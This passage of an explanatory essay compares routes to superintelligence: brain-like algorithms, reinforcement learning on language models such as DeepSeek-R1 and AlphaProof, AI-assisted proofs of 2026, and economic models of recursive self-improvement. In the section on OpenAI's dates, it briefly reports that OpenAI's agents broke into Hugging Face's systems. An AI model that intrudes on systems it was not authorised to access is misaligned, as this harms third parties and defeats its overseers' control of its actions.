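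The AlphaGo programs followed Greenblatt's pattern, at least in the hardware they needed to play. DeepMind first got the idea to work with a lot of hardware, then with much less. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the power rating of the chips running the version that beat Fan Hui at over 40,000 watts, and the rating for the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 10,000. The AlphaGo Zero program needed only a small fraction of either.

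### How much research it would take

Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that once the new kind of AI does something impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. It might happen within a single training run. By his reckoning, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The sudden jump Byrnes predicts doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks recursive self-improvement could happen too, but only near the end, when it would shorten an already short period.

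Byrnes's main reason is the simple core. He also thinks that anything that could stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence would have stopped it earlier. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but a brain-like system would have to develop understanding without that help. His example is children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language. A system that can do that, and can then do intellectual work beyond language models, has few obstacles left before superintelligence. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for what they were missing in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the broad outline.

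Greenblatt replied that people would mix imitation into the new method to get useful results sooner. The early, weaker versions would then already be doing valuable work, and progress would look gradual. Byrnes thinks the mixture would do harm. He imagines Alice, who has a brain module that makes her repeat whatever Bob says in a given situation. Normally she would notice that she didn't understand him and ask what he meant, but the module would stop her from doing that. Greenblatt answered that language models don't merely repeat things. For example, training on a lot of other people's code makes them better in all kinds of situations.

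Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument here. AlphaGo began by learning from human games and was the first program to beat a professional, so imitation at least didn't prevent that breakthrough. Language models trained on text and then with reinforcement learning have since solved famous open problems. Byrnes can still reply that a mixture no better than a language model wouldn't count as impressive by his definition.

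Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must have been useful in unfinished forms, and an unfinished copy should be useful too. Someone replied that people may not find the parts in the same order. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece.

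Byrnes's estimate depends heavily on its starting point, an "impressive" system, which roughly means one that does important things language models can't. That was a fairly low bar when he wrote, but it rises whenever language models improve. By late 2026 a new kind of AI would have to be extraordinary to meet it, so it would already be close to superintelligence almost by definition. This makes the estimate easier to believe than it was in 2025, but less informative about how much work the whole project would take.

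### The AlphaZero analogy

Byrnes compares brain-like AGI with AlphaZero because both learn from scratch. In his view, the hard part with AlphaZero is reaching the strength of a good human player, and after that it takes very little extra work to go far beyond any person.

Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman at Go takes 30 to 300 times more computation. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he shows most of his working, starting with the learning curve from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of about 2,400 after 15 hours, which he equates with the thousandth-best human player, and about 4,000 after 40 hours, somewhat better than the best human.

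To compare this with other skills, he converts ratings into standard deviations, a measure of how far someone stands from the average. Suppose that 100,000 people play Go seriously and that their skill follows a bell curve. The thousandth-best player is then about 2.3 standard deviations above the middle, and the best about 4.3. The program gained roughly 1.9 standard deviations while its training time grew 2.7-fold. If the same chips ran throughout, computing grew 2.7-fold as well, and the gain for a tenfold increase would be

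1.9 / log₁₀ 2.7 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations

With a million players instead of 100,000, the answer is about 3.9. Greenblatt settles on a range of 2 to 4, mainly because a smaller network would have reached 2,400 with less compute, so this curve makes the climb look too easy. He also worries that the weight changes shrink as training goes on, which can distort such comparisons. That probably matters little here, because in the schedule that Silver and colleagues published, the first reduction comes after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps, or around hour 41 if the steps were evenly spaced.

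He places a skilled human 2 standard deviations above the middle and a strongly superhuman player 7.5 above it, which is 3 more than the best human. To go from skilled to strongly superhuman, the program has to improve by 5.5 standard deviations.

| Gain from ten times more computing | Computing needed to gain 5.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times more |
| 3 standard deviations | 68 times more |
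| 2 standard deviations | 560 times more |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times more |

The first three rows roughly bracket his range of 30 to 300. The last uses his guess for AI systems that do research at the level of top humans, which he bases mostly on language models' exam and contest results. That row is too pessimistic, because he estimates that part of each tenfold increase also goes to faster systems and more copies of them. Even so, it shows how much the result depends on whether general intelligence behaves like Go.

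AlphaGo Zero's longer run provides a rough check that doesn't assume a bell curve. It lasted 40 days, 64 times as long as the 15 hours the short run took to reach a rating of 2,400. It also played 29 million games, compared with about 1 million in those 15 hours, using a network twice as deep, which comes to about 57 times as much computing. Its final rating was 5,185. If that rating is accurate, it would lose about one game in 900 to a player rated 4,000, but self-play tends to inflate ratings, and Silver and colleagues had to anchor theirs to matches against people. This is strongly superhuman by any ordinary standard, but it falls short of Greenblatt's definition because a standard deviation on this curve is worth over 800 points.

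So Greenblatt's range is reasonable for Go, but it has little bearing on Byrnes's claim about research. Between the two runs, DeepMind enlarged the network, retuned the search and trained for longer. Neither Greenblatt's estimate nor the check accounts for new ideas. Whether a factor of 300 matters depends on how much compute it takes to reach human level, which we can't learn from the AlphaZero analogy. If it takes one gaming GPU, a university could afford 300 of them. If it takes the largest cluster in the world, nobody could build one 300 times larger for many years.

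### How quickly Go programs passed people

Greenblatt also pointed out that computers as a whole took a long time to get through the human range. Go programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987 and reached superhuman play in 2017, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years for chess.

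Byrnes answered that most of those years belong to older methods. In his version of the analogy, language models correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. The ratings fit this well. Silver and Hassabis's chart rates the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and the first AlphaGo at about 3,100. AlphaGo Zero was above 5,000 two years after the match with Fan Hui. Its paper has 17 authors. If they had all worked on nothing else for those two years, the total would be 34 person-years, close to the top of Byrnes's range. The true figure could be higher, since papers rarely name everyone who helped.

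But as Greenblatt observed, the analogy also implies that language models will do a large share of human work before something better arrives, and that the better system will use enormous computing resources for a year or two. AlphaZero's history makes it look plausible that a small team could find the algorithm, but not that a small computer would be enough, because AlphaZero needed thousands of Google's chips to generate its games.

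### Whether people would make the discovery

Byrnes expects people to come up with the ideas for the new algorithm, with language models helping them as Google and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) already do. He wouldn't much care if language models discovered it instead, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

He revised part of this view in early 2026, in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He used to say that language models would "plateau", but he now thinks that was the wrong word, since chess engines haven't plateaued at chess either. He said that if he had been forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated what language models can now do.

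Byrnes still expects language models to fall short when new ideas have to build on other new ideas for a long time. A language model has most of its knowledge in its weights, which stay fixed after training. Whatever it learns later has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks a language model might invent a new mathematical concept but couldn't then spend months building a field on it. He doesn't think millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to interact with, would develop science as people did.

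Shapira suggested a simple fix, in which a second process takes notes on what the model learns and retrains it every few days. Byrnes doubts that this would work for open-ended discovery. One reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten suspects that the obstacle is mostly economic, because companies replace their models every few months and so have little reason to let each one keep learning.

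The strongest evidence on this point is an example Byrnes chose himself, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. People often tell him that somebody would have found a much better kind of AI by now if one were possible. He replies that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that even billions of dollars might not have been enough, yet the proof might turn out to be elegant. In November 2026, a proof found with the help of AI settled the conjecture.

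The proof supports the part of the analogy that Byrnes needs most. The Riemann hypothesis was provable all along, so a long failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. But the proof weakens his comparison with PyTorch, because mathematicians have had ordinary software for decades and solved the problem only after they had AI that could do mathematics. If finding the core of intelligence is like proving the Riemann hypothesis, AI will probably play a large part in it, and Byrnes's own scenario will partly follow the indirect route.

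He could reply that mathematics suits language models unusually well, because they have read so much of it and a computer can check a proof. No program can check a theory of the cortex this way. Researchers can, however, test a learning algorithm by training it and seeing what it learns, and if Byrnes is right about the gaming GPU, each test would need little computing power. A large company could have AI systems try thousands of candidates at once. But a nearly correct algorithm may look no better than a wrong one, which would leave an automated search with little to guide it. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to seem unimpressive until it is almost finished.

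### How long it might take

In June 2025 Byrnes estimated that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but stressed that nobody knows. He doesn't rule out 2030, because GPT-4 appeared only five years after the first large language models, and deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He doubts it will take less than five years, given how far the researchers he follows have got. He also thinks it could take until after 2050, because 2050 is not that far off.

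Scott Alexander has a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which appeared in 2026. His targets are people who think that superhuman AI must be far off because it needs a new approach, and he names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, not Byrnes. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last breakthrough was T years ago, a common form of the rule is

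chance that the next one takes more than t years = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Even someone who is sure that language models will fail should therefore take the next few years seriously.

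A weakness of this estimate is that it depends on when you start counting. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1950s without finding the brain's algorithm. If that search has lasted 70 years, the same formula gives an even chance that it will last at least another 70, and only about a 7% chance that it will succeed within five. Byrnes's range lies between these results, and the rule provides no basis for choosing one start date over another.

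Alexander also expects the large companies to be the ones who benefit. They have little reason to take risks on new approaches while language models keep improving, but if progress stalled, they would try every proposal they had, and they already own the data centres to scale up whatever worked. Progress would then continue from about where language models had stopped, at about the same rate. His prediction is plausible if the new algorithm needs a lot of computing to show what it can do. If Byrnes is right that it doesn't, the companies' data centres would give them a much smaller advantage over whoever has the idea.

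## The case for starting from language models

Silver's company plans to do without human data, and Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm to overtake language models. The leading AI laboratories instead pretrain a network on an enormous amount of human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the training after pretraining now often takes as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

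Starting from language models resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol before anyone had built a version that learned without them. If general intelligence develops in the same order, the first superintelligence may be trained on human text even if such text turns out to be unnecessary in principle.

### Why human text helps at the start

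Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that succeeded, so a program must sometimes succeed before it can learn. In self-play Go this happens from the start, because one side wins even when both play random moves. A program working on a mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat. If it typed letters and spaces at random, it would need about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts to produce a particular sentence of twenty characters. Its early attempts would all score zero, leaving the learning algorithm nothing to strengthen, which is roughly what happened to MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

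A pretrained model starts much closer to success. Before any reinforcement learning, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. If a model solves a given problem 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one correct solution about 93% of the time. But if it solves the problem one time in a million, almost every batch of 16 will contain no correct solution for it to learn from.

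### Learning from answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DeepSeek's method, a good example of training on verifiable rewards. In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, reasoning in words before it gives a final answer. A program then scores the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The program also rewards attempts that keep to the required layout, but it doesn't judge the reasoning.

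The program then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. Ignoring layout, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

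Training makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the changes small, the method gives no further reward for shifting an attempt's probability by more than a set limit. It also penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself, which the program replaces every 400 steps.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
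|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, but the model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly. Somebody therefore has to find questions of the right difficulty. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its opponent was always about as good as it was.

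The method also assigns credit less precisely than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's search gave the network a better target for every move, whereas this method gives a single score to a whole attempt, which may be thousands of words long. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the key idea.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues applied this training directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it human examples of step-by-step reasoning, because they suspected that human habits would limit what the model tried. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, up from 15.6% before the training. It solved 86.7% when it sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

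The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. AlphaZero played about eight times that many games to learn chess. The model's solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though nobody had told it to. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

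R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the company began training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of more readable, human-like reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME fell to 59.0% after this first stage, and later training raised it to 79.8%. On China's national olympiad, the finished model still scored lower than R1-Zero, at 78.8% against 88.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the small number of examples. The drop is also mild evidence for Silver and Sutton's worry that imitation passes on bad habits, although R1-Zero was also trained on plenty of human writing.

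### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, is closer to AlphaZero because it searches. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) explains how it learned.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A position consists of what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove, and a move is a short command that changes it. The network suggests promising commands and estimates how many steps remain, much as AlphaZero's network produced p and v. Each step subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

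The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Reinforcement learning began only after this, and a tenth of the training examples in that stage still came from the human proofs.

AlphaProof needed a supply of statements to prove, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written far too few statements in Lean, so a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways, to produce about 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation could still be useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

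For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training after it was given the question. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network trained on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, this training took two to three days for each problem AlphaProof solved. It proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and DeepMind's separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

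Hubert and colleagues describe pretraining as "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. They also point out that olympiad problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians keep adding new ones.

### Whether the training adds abilities

AlphaZero began with random moves, so it clearly learned chess from its games. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out what the model had picked up from human text. Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have a lot of potential for complex reasoning. If reinforcement learning only brings out that potential, it won't take a system very far beyond the people whose writing it learned from.

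Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions on the first attempt, but the pretrained versions overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

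Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

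Yue and colleagues found that models did gain new patterns of reasoning when they learned from a stronger model's solutions. A model can also learn from a teacher that isn't a language model. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6 by training it on records of self-play in board games.

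The best reply is that small improvements multiply. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues consider a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. To test the idea, they trained models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems followed the product of the single-step success rates fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

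Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, because a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time appears unable to solve the problem. But how it appears depends on the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success is 27% in 128 attempts and 92% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues consider 1,024 attempts practical, so by their standard the model already had the ability.

For long problems the distinction hardly matters. Suppose a problem takes a hundred steps, and training raises the success rate on each one from 90% to 99%. The chance of getting them all right goes from about 1 in 38,000 to better than 1 in 3. With a thousand steps at 90%, nobody could run enough attempts to find a success. Even an untrained AlphaZero would eventually play a perfect game of chess by chance, so it would be odd to say that a model already has an ability if seeing it succeed would take longer than the age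 of the universe.

The more important question is whether training can keep extending the range of problems a model can solve. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this with small models whose training data they controlled completely. The models first learned arithmetic puzzles with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on puzzles in that range made them more reliable but didn't help them solve more of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, also improved their results on puzzles with 15 to 20.

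In a related experiment, the researchers changed the stories around the puzzles. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over to a new kind of story when that kind made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it worked well at 1%. So the human data may need to cover a very wide range of subjects, but it doesn't need to cover any of them thoroughly.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced in some tests, but not all, the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning let models solve a wider range of logic puzzles of a kind that was probably rare in the pretraining text. On AIME problems, a model with 32 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning did better than its pretrained version at every number of attempts tested.

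Recent work also shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's solutions by changing only a few words. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a small pretrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever a version of it trained with reinforcement learning preferred a different next word, they used that version's choice. This changed about 4% of the words and produced 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the improvement.

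A few choices can be the hard part, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the abilities were already there. If a grandmaster chose 4% of a club player's moves, the club player might win many more games, but that wouldn't mean the grandmaster's skill had been latent in the club player. When the researchers used the pretrained model's own most probable word at the same points, most of the benefit beyond the opening disappeared. The trained model had learned which words to choose at those points, even if the pretrained model could produce the rest by itself.

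Yue and colleagues are probably right that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on short problems in familiar subjects. But a model that is more reliable on single steps can solve longer problems, and the next round of training can learn from those solutions. If this can continue for many rounds, starting from human text doesn't determine what the system can eventually do. We can't learn how many rounds are possible from small models and artificial puzzles.

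### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics has since provided a much harder test. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can produce infinite speeds. Its proof covers fluids with an outside force acting on them. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result that needs no such force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Three days later, AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, appeared.

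Alpöge found a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it within a day, according to *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Only weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that AI might prove the hypothesis around 2050.

Reinforcement learning may not deserve all the credit for this proof, though it would make little sense to say that a pretrained model could already have written it given enough attempts. A proof checker also helps, because it lets a model retry one step at a time. In the five-step problem above, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time needs about 17 tries if it can check each step before moving on, compared with about 400 if it has to write out the whole solution each time. Real proofs are harder because a step can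 be valid and still lead nowhere, but a long search with a checker can still make up for a lot of the model's unreliability.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that Alpöge also steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't fully understand yet. So the proof is better evidence of what a strong mathematician can do with a language model than of what a language model can do alone. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been writing a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI, which suggests that the problem may not have been far beyond people working without AI.

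The mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas people had already toyed with. One would expect this from a model trained on the existing literature that could combine its ideas more reliably than anyone else. Keating's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it looks completely different, but mathematicians will need months to work out how much of it is new.

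Claude is a language model, so its training began with human text. Genewein and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a standard later stage for such models. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so what people know about the public versions may not fully apply. This evidence doesn't show how much of the skill came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or search.

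The results are strong evidence that the laboratories' route works in mathematics, but people disagree about how far they extend beyond it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that has a definite test, including AI research. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a program can't check how well a wedding was planned.

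### What language models still lack

Genewein and colleagues say there is "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe won't be enough for human-level general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. They cite no survey, so the claim is best read as the impression of well-placed researchers. But they were aware of recent progress, since the current version of their report mentions the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other mathematical results by AI.

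The most familiar missing ability on their list is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skills from experience without losing old ones. Byrnes and Sutton also criticize models for lacking it, because their weights stay fixed after training. AlphaProof trained on variants of a problem while trying to solve it, which shows that updating a network's weights while it works on one problem can help. But each of these runs started from the same main network, so what the system learned on one problem didn't automatically help with the next.

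Memory is another gap. A standard transformer compares every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that work. Processing months of experience at once therefore takes a lot of computation. Researchers are trying designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length, as well as systems that store information outside the model and look it up. Genewein and colleagues also say that current models still struggle to make good decisions in interactive environments, where each action changes what happens next. AlphaZero made such decisions very well, but only in board games.

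They see most of these additions as an evolution of the current approach, because many people are already working on them with the strongest models. A completely new architecture or way of training would be a paradigm shift, which they think is more likely if the current approach stops improving. If evolution is enough, people could reach superintelligence by adding to the methods they already have, much as DeepMind improved AlphaGo. If it isn't, language models may still be useful in a way that AlphaGo wasn't, because they can help look for the architecture or training method that would replace them.

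## The case that AI systems will do the designing

People discussed machines that design their own successors long before language models existed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* compares this idea with AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress through self-play. But AlphaGo Zero only got better at playing Go, and people at DeepMind wrote the next learning algorithm, which is work that Good's machine would do itself.

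### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI has set dates for a plan of this kind. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal on time, and it left the March 2028 date unchanged.

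OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). A company that uses the intern is therefore still on the direct route, and would move to the indirect route by relying on the automated researcher.

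Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents took on more coding and experiments between January and August but still rarely did high-level planning. The 2028 date could also slip for safety reasons. OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it paused some of its reinforcement learning work after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

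### How AI research could speed itself up

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI does all of its research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up unless the next doubling of efficiency takes at least twice as much work.

Economists describe this balance with a number r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. To double efficiency once, the company has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

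2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table below assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for the current pace of software improvements in training.

| r | Time for each doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 65 months | 20 years |
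| 1.0 | Same as the last | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter than the last | 1 week | 15 months |

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress could still slow down even if machines did all the research. The table also shows no abrupt change at r = 1. A company with r = 1.2 would reach a thousandfold gain in a little over half the time it would take a company with r = 1.0.

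The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, it gives infinitely many doublings in the first 41 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

On the other hand, the first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

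### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages from that study, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Their model also assumes that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is generous because extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. The simpler formula above gives about 23 months for the same r, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

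It depends far more on r. The 90% ranges around Ho and Whitfill's estimates are wide, and two of the three include values well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips. If so, r is lower than it seems. Chan and colleagues also mention reasons r could be higher, such as improvements after pretraining, which most estimates leave out.

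In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which gives a company more AI researchers, from capability, which lets them do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates a separate return for each instead of a single number. Both returns have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

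His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency, because the share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

These estimates concern what would happen if AI took over more and more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, so AI is helping to build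 better AI, but not yet by enough. They think the figure has been rising.

### Computing power as a limit

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Tadepalli's model and the simple formula both leave out the chips needed for testing. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much weaker if small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones.

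Small experiments may not be enough to identify better designs. The transformer, for example, greatly outperforms older designs when there is a lot of computing power, but only slightly when there is little, so a million AI researchers who could run only small tests might have dismissed it. Still, people already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better.

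The limit is also less severe if the supply of chips can grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, but the result suggests that a little automation outside software could make up for a lot of diminishing returns. This route is slower than improving software alone, because people have to build factories and data centres.

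Another limit is the time it takes to produce each new model. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), feedback amplifies progress when a gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If each gain leads to one 1.5 times as large and a new generation takes six months, the effect of an early gain doubles about every ten months at best, however many AI researchers are at work. Training runs can already take three months or more, though companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

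Burtsev also shows that rapid progress isn't proof of this kind of feedback, because a company can speed up its research just by adding people or chips. So we can't tell from the rapid progress of 2026 whether r is above 1.

The value of r matters less for who will design a superintelligence than for how quickly they will do it. AI systems could have the decisive idea even if r were 0.7, although they might take decades to reach it. To do so, they need to be able to come up with better ways of learning.

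### Learning algorithms that machines designed

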